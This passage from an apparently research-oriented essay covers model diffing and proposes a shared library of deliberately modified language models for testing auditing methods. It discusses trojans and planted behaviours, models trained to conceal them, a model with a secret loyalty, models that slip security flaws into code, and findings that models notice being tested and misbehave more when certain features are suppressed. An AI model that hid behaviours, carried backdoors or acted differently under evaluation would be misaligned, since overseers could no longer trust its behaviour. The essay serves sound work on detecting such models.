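A meaningless hypothesis should have an accuracy of about 50%. Earlier work used a single score, $(n_+-n_-)/n$, which equals $f\,(2\,\mathrm{acc}-1)$. A hypothesis that applies to 10% of requests and is always right scores 0.1, and so does one that applies to every request and is right 55% of the time. The first could describe a rare but dangerous habit, while the second describes a very small difference.

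Other language models rated how interesting and how abstract each hypothesis was. A hypothesis can be too specific to be much use, like "uses '|' more often", or too vague, like "produces better responses". The last measure was the share of hypotheses that the judge accepted on the data they came from. The two methods did about equally well on accuracy, frequency and interest. The simpler method gave more abstract hypotheses, and the judge usually accepted a larger share of them.

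These measures assess only the differences that a method has reported. Kempf and colleagues acknowledge that the measures can't show which real differences the method missed, so planted behaviours are still needed to test for those.

### The model that assumed a female user

One test used a Qwen model fine-tuned on risky financial advice. Both methods found that it gave harmful advice. The simpler method's version of this hypothesis was 100% accurate but applied to only 3.4% of the requests. That method also correctly reported that the model's answers had become much shorter. They averaged 68 tokens, compared with 496 for the original model. This change applied to 83% of the requests and was by far the more visible of the two, but it would count as a false positive if the label mentioned only financial advice.

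The other model with a planted change was a version of Gemma 2 9B fine-tuned to assume that its user is a woman. Neither method found this assumption. Both reported shorter, less detailed answers that were sometimes repetitive or incomplete, and the simpler method also reported more invented facts. Scoring against the label alone would give both methods a precision of zero, which is misleading because the fine-tuning did cause the differences they reported.

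The model did show the missed assumption, that the user is female, when the team asked it questions such as what to wear to a wedding. But only 57 of the 1,000 WildChat requests were likely to bring it out. The team sampled 200 answers to each of these from both models. Each model assumed a female user less than 7% of the time, with no significant difference between them. A larger set of 513 suitable requests gave the same result.

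The judges were also inconsistent. Two answers about packing for Morocco advised modest clothing "especially for women", and the same judge decided that one assumed a female user and the other didn't. The answers contained so little evidence of the assumption that no method reading only those answers could have found it. The team thinks a method with access to the model's internals might have found it, but didn't test one. A high expression rate on well-chosen prompts therefore doesn't guarantee that a behaviour will appear in the text a method is given.

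### What diffing finds in ordinary training

Ordinary chat or preference training makes changes that nobody planted, so researchers have to check reported differences in other ways. The crosscoder work on chat-tuned models did this by measuring how far interventions on the reported features moved the base model towards the chat model.

Boughorbel, Dalvi and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Leaderboard*, studied a chat version of Gemma 2 9B before and after further preference training with SimPO. The training raised the model's rating on LMArena, a leaderboard based on people's votes, by 20 points, or 15 after adjusting for writing style. But a crosscoder trained on the two versions found no features exclusive to either.

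The team then trained two more crosscoders, comparing each version with the pretrained model from before chat training. They found 113 features exclusive to the original chat version and 92 exclusive to the SimPO version. A language model sorted these features into categories, and the team compared each category's share. The share for language abilities rose from 6.25% to 8.99%, a reported increase of 43.8%, but the number of features rose only from about seven to about eight. The share for safety rose by a reported 32.8%, as the number of features went from about 18 to about 20. Labelling one or two features differently could change these results considerably.

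The two lists also come from separately trained crosscoders, which might have learned different features even from identical models. As a check, the team compared the categories with leaderboard scores. They say the scores reflect a fall in the category that includes code and maths, but the SimPO version's coding score rose, and its maths score fell only after the style adjustment. They acknowledge they can't show that the features caused any change in performance. The direct comparison is more informative. People could tell the model had changed, but the crosscoder found nothing new, perhaps because the training mostly altered how the model used features it already had.

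Some evidence suggests that ordinary training can work this way. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) looked for the attention heads (separate units within an attention layer) that make a chat model agree with a user's wrong answer. Seven of the ten most important early heads and nine of the ten most important late ones were also among the most important in the pretrained model. Chat training hardly changed the heads that retrieve an answer but amplified those that carry the user's opinion. A method that looks only for new features could miss this change.

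Another approach, *BehaviorBox* (2025), finds kinds of text that one model predicts better than another. The chat version of Llama 2 7B was clearly worse than its base at predicting text overall, but it was better on 17 of the 26 kinds of text identified, including several narrative styles. Across the Llama and OLMo models tested, the post-trained versions tended to be better at predicting conversational phrases. These are measured differences in performance, so they are easier to trust than a feature's name, but they don't show what changed inside the model.

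A stricter check is to rebuild the reported change, which *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) calls constructive model diffing. The researchers build the difference between a base model and a reasoning model out of interpretable parts, then measure how much of the performance gap this recovers. If the base model got 40% of problems right and the reasoning model 80%, a reconstruction that reached 70% would recover three quarters of the gap. The missing quarter would be a sign that the explanation was incomplete, which the accuracy of individual hypotheses can't show. But high recovery doesn't prove that training produced the improvement in the same way.

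### Tracing a change in a released model

Developers have also used diffing on models they were about to release. For Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025), researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on one snapshot of the model and used it to compare an early snapshot with the final one. On tests of misaligned behaviour, several features for fake or fictional content were among the ten whose activity had increased most. The final snapshot's outputs also included more frequent statements that it was being tested.

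To see whether these features mattered, the team suppressed them, along with other directions related to testing, in 100 scenarios that gave the model an opportunity to misbehave. The model never misbehaved without steering. Suppressing some of the directions raised the rate of misbehaviour to as much as 8 or 9%, whereas suppressing ten random features left it at zero. Exaggerating the difference between Claude Sonnet 4.5's logits and an earlier model's also made the model say more often that the scenario was a test. This is good evidence that diffing had found a real change with some effect on behaviour. But the effect varied a lot between tests, and the features only weakly predicted when the unsteered model would misbehave.

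The cause is less clear. Some of the training had used scenarios very similar to these tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for a later model, Claude Opus 4.5, describes removing such scenarios and other training that the company suspected of making the problem worse. The rate at which the model mentioned being tested was lower in an early snapshot, but it rose during training and ended near that of Sonnet 4.5. The researchers suspect that training the model to think about why users ask things was partly responsible, but say they can't fully determine the origin. A later system card reports a significantly higher rate for Claude Sonnet 5 than for earlier models. Because Anthropic changed several parts of the training between models, these comparisons can't isolate a single cause.

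OpenAI traced an unplanned change to a likely cause, but without a formal diffing method. *Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how the company's models began to mention goblins and other creatures in metaphors. Users had complained about the model's overfamiliar tone, and a researcher asked that the investigation into those complaints include the creature words. After GPT-5.1's release, ChatGPT used the word "goblin" 2.75 times as often as before.

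OpenAI later found that an optional "Nerdy" personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. It then compared training answers to the same task with and without the creature words. In 76.2% of the datasets examined, the reward meant to encourage this personality tended to favour the answers with those words. During training, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in answers written with and without the personality. OpenAI thinks the habit spread partly because later training reused some of the model's own answers.

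The account is convincing, though it doesn't report an experiment that retrained the same model with only that reward removed. The case would be a useful test for diffing methods because the answer is now fairly well known. A method that counts tokens with increased scores might have detected "goblin" early, while one that looks for a new concept might have found nothing. No developer seems to have publicly reported finding an unplanned change by formal model diffing and then establishing its cause.

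### Do planted tests set an upper limit?

A method's score on planted changes may be an upper limit on how well it will do with ordinary ones, because planted changes seem easier to find. Researchers usually plant one narrow behaviour and train until it is strong. Ordinary training makes many changes at once, some of them slight, and nobody knows which prompts will reveal them.

Some results fit this argument. The Activation Difference Lens worked very well on narrow fine-tunes but found little in models given broad chat training. Kempf and colleagues also compared two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. Their hypotheses averaged above 87% accuracy on the planted models, but on Gemini they averaged only 63.4% with the simpler method and 72.3% with the sparse autoencoder.

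But lower accuracy doesn't necessarily mean that the methods worked less well on Gemini. Suppose one model uses headings in 80% of its answers and the other in 5%, independently of each other, and the judge makes a choice only when exactly one answer has them. The hypothesis that the first model uses more headings will have an accuracy of

$$\frac{0.80\times0.95}{0.80\times0.95+0.05\times0.20}\approx 99\%$$

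If the other model's rate is 60% instead of 5%, the accuracy falls to 73%, although the hypothesis is just as true. The lower scores on Gemini may therefore reflect smaller differences, as the team suggests. We can't tell from the scores whether the methods missed more differences, because nobody outside Google has a full list of what changed.

The methods found real differences in Gemini. Both found that the newer version used more tables, and a direct count confirmed that the share of answers with tables had risen from 0.7% to 13.9%. The same methods had failed to find the planted assumption about women. An ordinary change that shows up in many answers can be easier to find than a planted one that rarely appears.

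Other properties of a library can make planted changes harder to find. Researchers may train a model to conceal its planted behaviour, or planting a change may cause side effects that hide it. A method that reports only the ten largest differences will miss a planted change that ranks behind ten side effects, though it might report an ordinary change of the same size in a model with fewer side effects. Tests on a library of narrow fine-tunes may also underestimate a method that suits larger differences. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* found meaningful features when comparing unrelated models, but in preliminary experiments its method had trouble comparing base models with their fine-tunes.

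So a score on planted changes is an upper limit only for ordinary changes that are similar in kind and harder to detect. A low score on a hidden assumption about the user is little evidence of how well the method would detect a change in formatting. To measure how well scores transfer, researchers would need to run the same methods on planted changes and on ordinary ones whose effects they had established independently.

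### Models with no natural reference

Diffing is harder when there is no earlier version to compare with, for instance because a developer has trained a new model from scratch or released only the finished one. An auditor can compare it with another developer's model, but this doesn't show what training changed in either one. It also misses anything the two models share, such as an equal tendency to flatter users.

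*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* tried this on two pairs of models, including Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen3 8B. The features that seemed exclusive to Qwen included one for agreement with the Chinese Communist Party's positions, and Llama's included one for American exceptionalism. The researchers had expected such political differences, but not a feature in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B that controls whether it refuses to reproduce copyrighted text. When they strengthened this feature, the model cited copyright in refusing even to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. When they suppressed it, the model attempted texts it would otherwise have refused, though it mostly made them up.

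Without a label, the researchers needed another way to test whether a feature was exclusive to one model. They trained a linear map from one model's activations to the other's and used it to translate the feature's direction. They then steered each model with its own version of the direction, and a judge rated how similar the effects were from 1 to 5. The exclusivity score was 6 minus this rating. The political and copyright features all scored 5, the maximum. But a high score can also result from a bad translation, and it doesn't show that the other model lacks the concept.

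The researchers say that most of the features their method marked as exclusive did not correspond to meaningful differences in behaviour. Some results also depended on how they trained the crosscoder. The feature for the Party's positions appeared in all five runs, the one for American exceptionalism in four, and narrower features about Chinese politics in only two or three. They recommend using the method to find possible differences, which other tests can then check.

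Some open models offer much better references. *Represented but misread* (2026) uses models from the OLMo and Apertus families, whose developers released the training data and a checkpoint after each stage of post-training. Each stage is an ordinary change with a known cause, although nobody has a complete list of its effects. Comparing checkpoints can still produce false findings. Barez and colleagues explain that a feature's direction can drift during training while its meaning stays the same.

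Researchers can also use OLMo 3 7B to compare different kinds of training from the same starting point. Its developers trained one version for explicit reasoning, one for conversation, and one with reinforcement learning alone, without the usual training on demonstrations. If a diffing method attributes a new behavior to the demonstrations, researchers can check whether the version trained without them shows it too.

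## A design for a shared library

Nobody has built the library described here. It is a hypothetical design with illustrative numbers, combining parts that different research groups have tried separately.

The core of the library is 240 modified models. Researchers plant ten behaviours with each of four recipes in each of two base models, and train every version with three random seeds ($10\times4\times2\times3=240$). Another 60 models are null modifications, 15 for each recipe. Three of the recipes are demonstrations, synthetic documents and preference pairs. The fourth is distillation from a preference-trained teacher, included because *The Model Organism Lottery* found that it produced models about as hard to interpret as integrated training did, with much less compute. Each base model can supply the teachers for the other.

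Some of the ten behaviours should appear in most conversations, and others only after a trigger. Some should involve distinctive words, like a preference for Italian food, and others should not, like agreeing too readily with the user. If all of them involved distinctive words, the library would favour methods that count tokens.

Each behaviour is planted with every recipe, so researchers can estimate what the recipe contributes. Chandrasekaran and colleagues could not do the equivalent for plate position in CPJUMP1 because they had too few different perturbations at each well position. With more, they might have reduced the layout effects by subtracting the average profile at each position.

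### The errors that each part catches

| Part of the library | Error it catches |
|---|---|
| Sister modifications from four recipes | A method detects the recipe and gets credit for the behaviour |
| Null modifications for each recipe | A method reports a planted behaviour where there is none |
| Positive controls | Researchers mistake a broken implementation for a weak method |
| Dose series | A method works only on unrealistically strong behaviours |
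| Pairs of behaviours | A method finds one change and misses another |
| Landmarks on every base model | Researchers mistake a change of base model for a change in the method |
| Three seeds | A result depends on the luck of one training run |

Sisters are useful only if their expression rates match and they don't share side effects. If one language model writes the training data for all four recipes, the sisters could share its style as a side effect, just as guides that cut near the same gene share chromosome damage. At least two models should therefore write the data.

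Each recipe needs its own kind of null modification, in which nothing is planted. For preference pairs, researchers can choose the preferred answer at random. For distillation, the teacher can be an unmodified model. Nulls for synthetic documents are harder to design, because any narrow set of documents teaches the model a subject. Some of these nulls should use accurate documents about a narrow subject, such as cakes. A method that reports "baking" on such a model is right, but one that reports false beliefs about baking has made a false discovery.

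Nulls, the datasets with nothing planted, can expose methods that produce false positives. *LLM GerryMandering* tested four further variants of published audit methods, and two of them flagged something in every null. Only about 1% of those two variants' flags across the benchmark were correct.

Sixty nulls are enough to catch a method this bad, but too few to show that a method is very good. A method with a 5% false positive rate has a $0.95^{60}$, or about 4.6%, chance of passing all 60, so a perfect record only rules out rates above roughly 5%. A perfect record on the 15 nulls of a single recipe only rules out rates above 18%. Ruling out rates above 1% would take about 300 nulls.

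Whether methods are compared at a false positive rate of 1% or 5% can change which one detects more. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (2025) tested an agent on harmful fine-tunes, with harmless ones as controls. With one set of tools, the agent detected 4.2% of the harmful models at a false positive rate of 1% and 59.5% at a rate of 5%. With another set, it detected 47.7% at the 1% rate and 57.6% at the 5% rate.

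Researchers can't use nulls to tell which reports about a planted model are false, because the model's label leaves out side effects. They can, however, test each report about behaviour on new outputs and limit the false discovery rate, the expected share of accepted reports that are wrong. *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (Madras, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found false discovery rates of 40 to 95% for existing methods that use language models to search for behaviours, including one adapted from *AuditBench*.

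Their remedy uses e-values. An e-value is a non-negative score whose average is at most 1 if the reported behaviour is absent, so a large value is evidence that the behaviour is real. To keep the false discovery rate below $\alpha$ among $K$ reports, researchers sort the e-values from largest to smallest and accept the top $k$, for the largest $k$ that satisfies

$$\frac{k\,E_{[k]}}{K}\ge\frac{1}{\alpha}$$

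where $E_{[k]}$ is the $k$-th largest value. Suppose there are ten reports with e-values of 120, 60, 40, 12 and six values below 5, and $\alpha$ is 0.1. The left side is 12 for each of the first three reports and 4.8 for the fourth, so researchers accept three. The guarantee holds even when the reports are about related behaviours. It has a cost, since adding this step reduced the number of true discoveries by 36% on average for the same number of queries. Madras and colleagues recover some of the loss with a method called DISCO, which doesn't require researchers to fix the number of reports in advance. None of this applies to a claim about an internal feature, which still needs an intervention.

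Positive controls should be so easy that any sound method passes them. For methods that compare activations, researchers can add a known vector at one layer on every text. For methods that read outputs, they can train a model to end every answer with the same sentence. *CleanScore* (2026), a paper on detecting benchmark questions that leaked into training data, trained models on 100 of 200 test problems and left out the other 100. Fine-tuning changed performance on everything, often for the worse, so the paper measured how much more it changed on the leaked problems than on the others. A library could likewise include a model trained on ten of twenty invented facts, with the other ten kept for comparison.

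A classifier trained with the label can also show whether a model's activations contain the information a discovery method is meant to find. TrojAI, a programme of the US intelligence research agency IARPA, tested methods for distinguishing trojaned models from clean ones. Its final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes simple linear classifiers that predict from a language model's activations whether a trojan is active. At the best layer, the median score was 0.993, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Such a classifier can't discover a trojan, because its training requires the trigger. But if it succeeds on a model where a discovery method finds nothing, missing information in the activations can't explain the method's failure.

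In a separate experiment, the TrojAI researchers trained sparse autoencoders on a clean model and on a trojaned model whose trigger was the word "playfully". They compared the features active on texts with and without the trigger. At several layers, the two sets overlapped less in the trojaned model than in the clean one, as one would expect if the autoencoder had learned a trojan feature. But the overlap was also lower in a control comparison between harmless texts, so the trigger couldn't explain the difference.

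### Doses, pairs and landmarks

Scaling adapters by $q$ gives modifications of different strengths without extra training. Researchers could take one seed of each of the 80 combinations of behaviour, recipe and base model and set $q$ to 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, which gives another 240 versions. After measuring each version's expression rate, they could report the lowest rate at which a method finds half of the behaviours. A finding that doesn't get stronger with $q$ probably comes from something other than the modification.

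TrojAI's results with weakly planted trojans show why one strength isn't enough. On question-answering models, the median drop in detector scores was less than 0.05 when the trojans were much less reliable. In a later round with large language models, four detectors had perfect scores on the original test, but on a set with 12 models with weaker trojans, their scores varied widely and the worst was close to guessing. Scaling down an adapter weakens its side effects as well as the behaviour, so the series should also include a few models trained separately to a low expression rate.

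For the pairs, researchers can add two adapters to the same base model:

$$W=W_0+\Delta W_A+\Delta W_B$$

*AuditBench* already combines two adapters, one for the behaviour and one for concealing it, but the team trained the second with the first in place. Adapters trained separately may interfere with each other, so researchers have to measure both behaviours again after combining them. Ten behaviours give 45 possible pairs, but ten well-chosen pairs would include every behaviour twice. A method that keeps only the strongest direction of the weight change might find one behaviour in a pair and miss the other. TrojAI put up to four triggers in one image classifier.

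The landmarks are a small set of models that maintainers rebuild on every new base model. Three behaviours, each made with four recipes, plus one null per recipe, make 16 models. If a method's score on them falls when the base model changes, the choice of behaviours can't be the reason. The rebuilt models need the same expression rates as the old ones, which will usually require new training settings.

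### What each entry should record

An entry should contain enough information for somebody else to rebuild the model, check its label and judge whether a test on it was fair:

- the exact version of the base model, and any system prompt on which the behaviour depends (the *AuditBench* models are told that they are "PRISM-4 from Nexus Research")
- the training data, the model that wrote them, the random seed and the settings, such as *AuditBench*'s adapters of rank 64, single pass through the data and learning rate of 0.00002
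- the intended behaviour, its trigger, and similar inputs that should not trigger it
- the expression rate with and without the trigger, the prompts used to measure it, and the judge
- the scores for general ability and naturalness that Wang and colleagues propose
- side effects found so far, with the evidence for each, and any odd habits the base model already had
- the methods whose developers have already worked with the entry

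The list of side effects will grow as people use the library, so every published score should include the version of the labels used to compute it. *AuditBench* did not remove the base model's own behaviors, so an agent may correctly report one that nobody planted.

Maintainers also need a rule for accepting entries. Wang and colleagues treat the training of a model organism as a constrained problem, which a library could adopt directly:

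$$\max R \quad\text{subject to}\quad V_k\ge b_k$$

Here $R$ is the strength of the behaviour, each $V_k$ is a score for ability or naturalness, and $b_k$ is its lowest acceptable value. Maintainers should set these limits before training, since otherwise they may be tempted to lower them for a model that took a lot of work.

Rejected models are still worth keeping. TrojAI built 19,264 models for its rounds, and another 28,235 were left over because they were surplus or failed the standards for accuracy or trojan strength. According to their public catalogue entry, *Trojan Detection Software Challenge*, the leftover models may be poorly trained, and users should check each model's metadata. The tests on weak trojans used models that had failed the original criteria.

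### Why sisters may not find each other

The simplest test of a method on this library is to compute a profile for each model and check whether sisters have similar profiles. A profile could be the average change in activations on a fixed set of texts. These profiles can be compared only among models built from the same base model, because the activations of different base models have different coordinates.

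In an invented example with two behaviours and two recipes, each behaviour adds 1 to a profile and each recipe leaves a trace of size 2.

| Model | Italian food | Submarines | Document trace | Preference trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italian food, documents | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Italian food, preferences | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Submarines, documents | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Submarines, preferences | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

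Every profile has a squared length of 5, so the cosine is $1/5=0.2$ between the two Italian-food models and $4/5=0.8$ between the two document-trained models. The models cluster by recipe. For each query, the sister ranks second of three, so the average precision is 0.5. Random rankings would average 0.61, so the method scores below chance even though every profile contains the correct behaviour.

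The same thing can be harder to notice in the full library. On one base model there are 120 models. For any query, 9 have the same behaviour from another recipe, 27 have a different behaviour from the same recipe, and 81 have neither in common. The remaining two differ from the query only in their seed. If the scorer leaves those two out, the 27 wrong models come first and the nine sisters take ranks 28 to 36:

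$$\mathrm{AP}=\frac{1}{9}\sum_{k=1}^{9}\frac{k}{27+k}\approx 0.15$$

Random rankings would average about 0.11, so this result looks like a weak success, even though the first 27 answers are all wrong. If the scorer counts the other two seeds as correct matches, the average precision rises to 0.35 and the nearest neighbour is always counted as correct. A paper could then report perfect top-one retrieval for a method that mostly detects the recipe. The scorer should treat seeds as replicates and count only models from different recipes as sisters.

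The nulls can be used to correct the profiles. If the average null is (0, 0, 2, 0) for document training and (0, 0, 0, 2) for preference training, subtracting the matching null from each model's profile leaves only the behaviour, and sisters match perfectly. The correction doesn't have to be exact. If it leaves a recipe trace of 0.5, the cosine is still 0.8 between sisters and 0.2 between models that share only a recipe.

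Celik and colleagues made a similar correction by centring each batch of cells on its controls. They also used a stronger method that matches how the controls' measurements vary together, which improved every score on one dataset. That method would be difficult to use here because 15 nulls per recipe, split between two base models, are too few to estimate the correlations among hundreds of measurements.

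### How much evidence repeated runs provide

An agent's repeated runs on one model have a lot in common. If a model reveals its behaviour easily, most of the runs will succeed, and if it doesn't, most will fail. Suppose that each run's result has variance $\sigma^2$ and that any two runs on the same model have a correlation of $\rho$. The average of $m$ runs then has the variance

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{m}\bigl[1+(m-1)\rho\bigr]$$

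The part in brackets is the design effect, which shows how much larger the variance is than it would be with independent runs.

*AuditBench* ran its agent 16 times on each of 56 models, or 896 times per tool. If the correlation between runs on the same model is 0.5, the design effect is $1+15\times0.5=8.5$, and the 896 runs carry about as much information as $896/8.5\approx105$ independent ones. For a success rate near 50%, the 95% margin of error grows from about 3 percentage points to nearly 10. The 0.5 is only an illustration, and researchers should estimate the real value from their own runs.

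More runs would add little. Even with unlimited runs, each model could provide at most $1/\rho=2$ independent results, or 112 in total. Four runs per model would already provide the equivalent of about 90, with a quarter of the computation.

Researchers can compare two tools more precisely than this suggests if they run both on the same models and take the difference in success rates on each model. A very easy model raises both scores, so its effect mostly cancels out. Researchers still have only 56 differences to average, and models with the same behaviour aren't independent.

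The proposed library has this weakness too. Its 240 models contain only ten behaviours, with 24 models each. If models with the same behaviour have a correlation of 0.3, the design effect is $1+23\times0.3=7.9$, and the 240 models are equivalent to about 30 independent ones. Planting 30 behaviours with a single seed would take the same number of training runs and raise that figure to about 77, which is probably better for estimating how a method will do on new behaviours. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, the order of the training data mattered less than the recipe, so a real project could keep three seeds for the landmarks and use the remaining runs for more behaviours.

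### Sealed tests and the TrojAI record

If the answers are public, developers can adjust a method until it finds them, even without meaning to. TrojAI dealt with this by dividing the models in most rounds into three sets. One round in February 2021 had 1,007 image classifiers for training, 288 for testing and 288 in reserve. The research teams received only the training models and sent their software to NIST, the US standards institute, which ran it on the hidden models without a network connection and published the scores. A team could submit roughly every 12 hours.

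Some teams overfit to the training models. In that round, one team's second, third and fourth submissions did very well on the training models and poorly on both hidden sets. Its fifth submission did worse on the training models but better on the hidden ones, well enough to beat the round. Among the teams examined, scores on the test set were not clearly better than on the reserve set, so repeated submissions don't seem to have revealed much about the hidden answers.

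Reese and colleagues tested detectors from three image rounds on models from the other rounds. Although the tests were sealed, many detectors that did well in their own round did poorly in the others. One team's later submissions did better across rounds, so the changing rounds may have encouraged more general methods. But a hidden test built in the same way as the public models mostly measures success on that kind of model, so the sealed part of a library should include at least one recipe that doesn't appear in the public part.

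The sealed models should also have different behaviours from the published ones. The *AuditBench* team developed its tools on 12 models with six of the behaviours, but 12 other models have the same six behaviours and were trained more strongly not to disclose them. A tool designed around the first group could have an advantage on the second. With ten behaviours, maintainers might publish four, seal four for regular testing and keep two for a final test. These groups are small, which is another reason to want more than ten behaviours.

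TrojAI's arrangement would need changes to work for investigator agents. Its detectors only had to give the probability that a model contained a trojan, and they could run offline. An agent usually depends on a commercial language model that it reaches over the internet, so it could leak the hidden answers. Maintainers could host an open model for all the agents, or allow a single monitored connection. They would also need to replace the sealed behaviours from time to time, because an agent's language model might have been trained on papers that reveal them.

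The scoring rule can influence the methods. TrojAI first used a score that heavily penalised confident mistakes, so teams spent a lot of time adjusting their probabilities and keeping them away from 0 and 1. The programme later switched to ROC-AUC, which measures how well a detector ranks trojaned models above clean ones.

The maintainers can also make mistakes or change their minds. The *CleanScore* researchers froze the materials for a larger audit, which they have not yet run, and computed a hash, a short code that changes if anyone edits the materials. A library could publish hashes of its sealed labels. Once it revealed the labels, anyone could check that nobody had changed them after seeing the results.

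### Cost and upkeep

A collection of large language models needs much more storage. TrojAI's 19,264 models take up about 3.3 terabytes, an average of 0.17 gigabytes each. The 24 models in its first round on large language models take up 305 gigabytes, or nearly 13 gigabytes each.

Adapters need less storage than full copies of a model. Three hundred full copies of a model with eight billion weights would take about 4.8 terabytes at two bytes per weight. For 4,000-by-4,000 matrices, rank-64 adapters have about 3% as many weights, so 300 of them would take roughly 150 gigabytes. But an adapter-only library would favour methods that rely on changes being low-rank, so maintainers should also train some of the landmarks by changing every weight.

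Testing will probably cost more than storage. In *AuditBench*, an agent writes 25,000 tokens in each investigation. Four runs on each of the 300 models would take 30 million tokens per tool, not counting the text the tools return.

The library will need ongoing upkeep, because each adapter fits only the base model it was trained on and researchers will want results on newer models. Methods may not carry over to those models either. TrojAI's detectors were very sensitive to training settings such as the learning rate, and teams needed significant work to move a technique from images to language. The programme's final report lists larger frontier models, reasoning models and agents among the areas it left largely unexplored.

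Rebuilding all 300 models for every new base model would be wasteful. Maintainers could rebuild the 16 landmarks first and extend the collection only if methods give different results on them. They should also keep the old models, because otherwise nobody could tell whether a new method is better than an old one or was only tested on easier models.

### Releasing models with harmful behaviours

Researchers can answer many questions about methods without using a harmful behaviour. A preference for Italian food is as good as a dangerous preference for testing whether a tool can find a context-dependent habit, and a model with that preference is safe for anyone to download. But harmful training may have wider effects, as emergent misalignment shows, so a library of only harmless quirks would leave out an important class of changes.

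*AuditBench* released all its models, including one that slips security weaknesses into reward functions and one with a secret loyalty to Russia's interests. Releasing them has made later research much easier. The risk is probably small, since the models are weaker than current systems and anyone could use the published method to train similar ones. That argument doesn't apply to a model trained to help with biological weapons, because its weights would be useful to an attacker.

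Someone could also use a modified model by mistake. TrojAI's researchers considered attackers who add a trojan to a popular model and upload it again under a similar name. A library could accidentally cause the same confusion if people copied its models without their warnings. It would help to distribute adapters separately from the base models and to include in every file a standard notice that the model was deliberately modified, though the notice wouldn't have to name the behaviour.

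Maintainers could divide the collection by risk. They would publish the harmless models, give vetted researchers access to moderately harmful ones, and keep the most dangerous on a closed server. Researchers would submit their tools to run on that server, as TrojAI's teams did. This makes exploratory work slower, so each closed model should have a public counterpart made with the same recipe but given a harmless behaviour. Maintainers should handle training documents as carefully as weights, because if the documents spread across the web, a later model could learn both the planted behaviour and the answer to the test.

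### Where the comparison with biology fails

In some ways, models are much better experimental material than cells. Researchers can copy a model exactly, give the original and the modified version the same text, and record every activation. They can remove an adapter to get the base model back, but they can't undo a gene knockout and recover the same cell. Two laboratories with the same weights and software should get nearly identical activations and so avoid most of the batch effects that troubled the cell-imaging consortium.

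Exact copies of a model can give a false sense of replication, though. Running the same model file again repeats only the measurement, so any accident of its training is present in every run. A second well of cells, by contrast, repeats at least part of the experiment, including the treatment. For a model, the closest equivalent to repeating the experiment is to train it again with a new seed.

Biologists also share a list of named genes. PLK1 refers to the same gene in bone and lung cells, and a guide designed for it will usually work in either. Language models have no shared list of features. Feature 111 in one model's dictionary does not correspond to feature 111 in another's, and the two models may not divide a concept into features in the same way. Labels that work across base models must therefore describe behaviour, which people can measure in any model. Even then, a newer model may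 need different training to show the same behaviour.

A language model can go out of date in a year or two, whereas the cell lines in the first Connectivity Map are still in use twenty years later. A library's older entries may then be of little use for studying the models people want to examine. Newer models may also recognise that they are being tested and behave differently, a problem with no real equivalent in cell lines.
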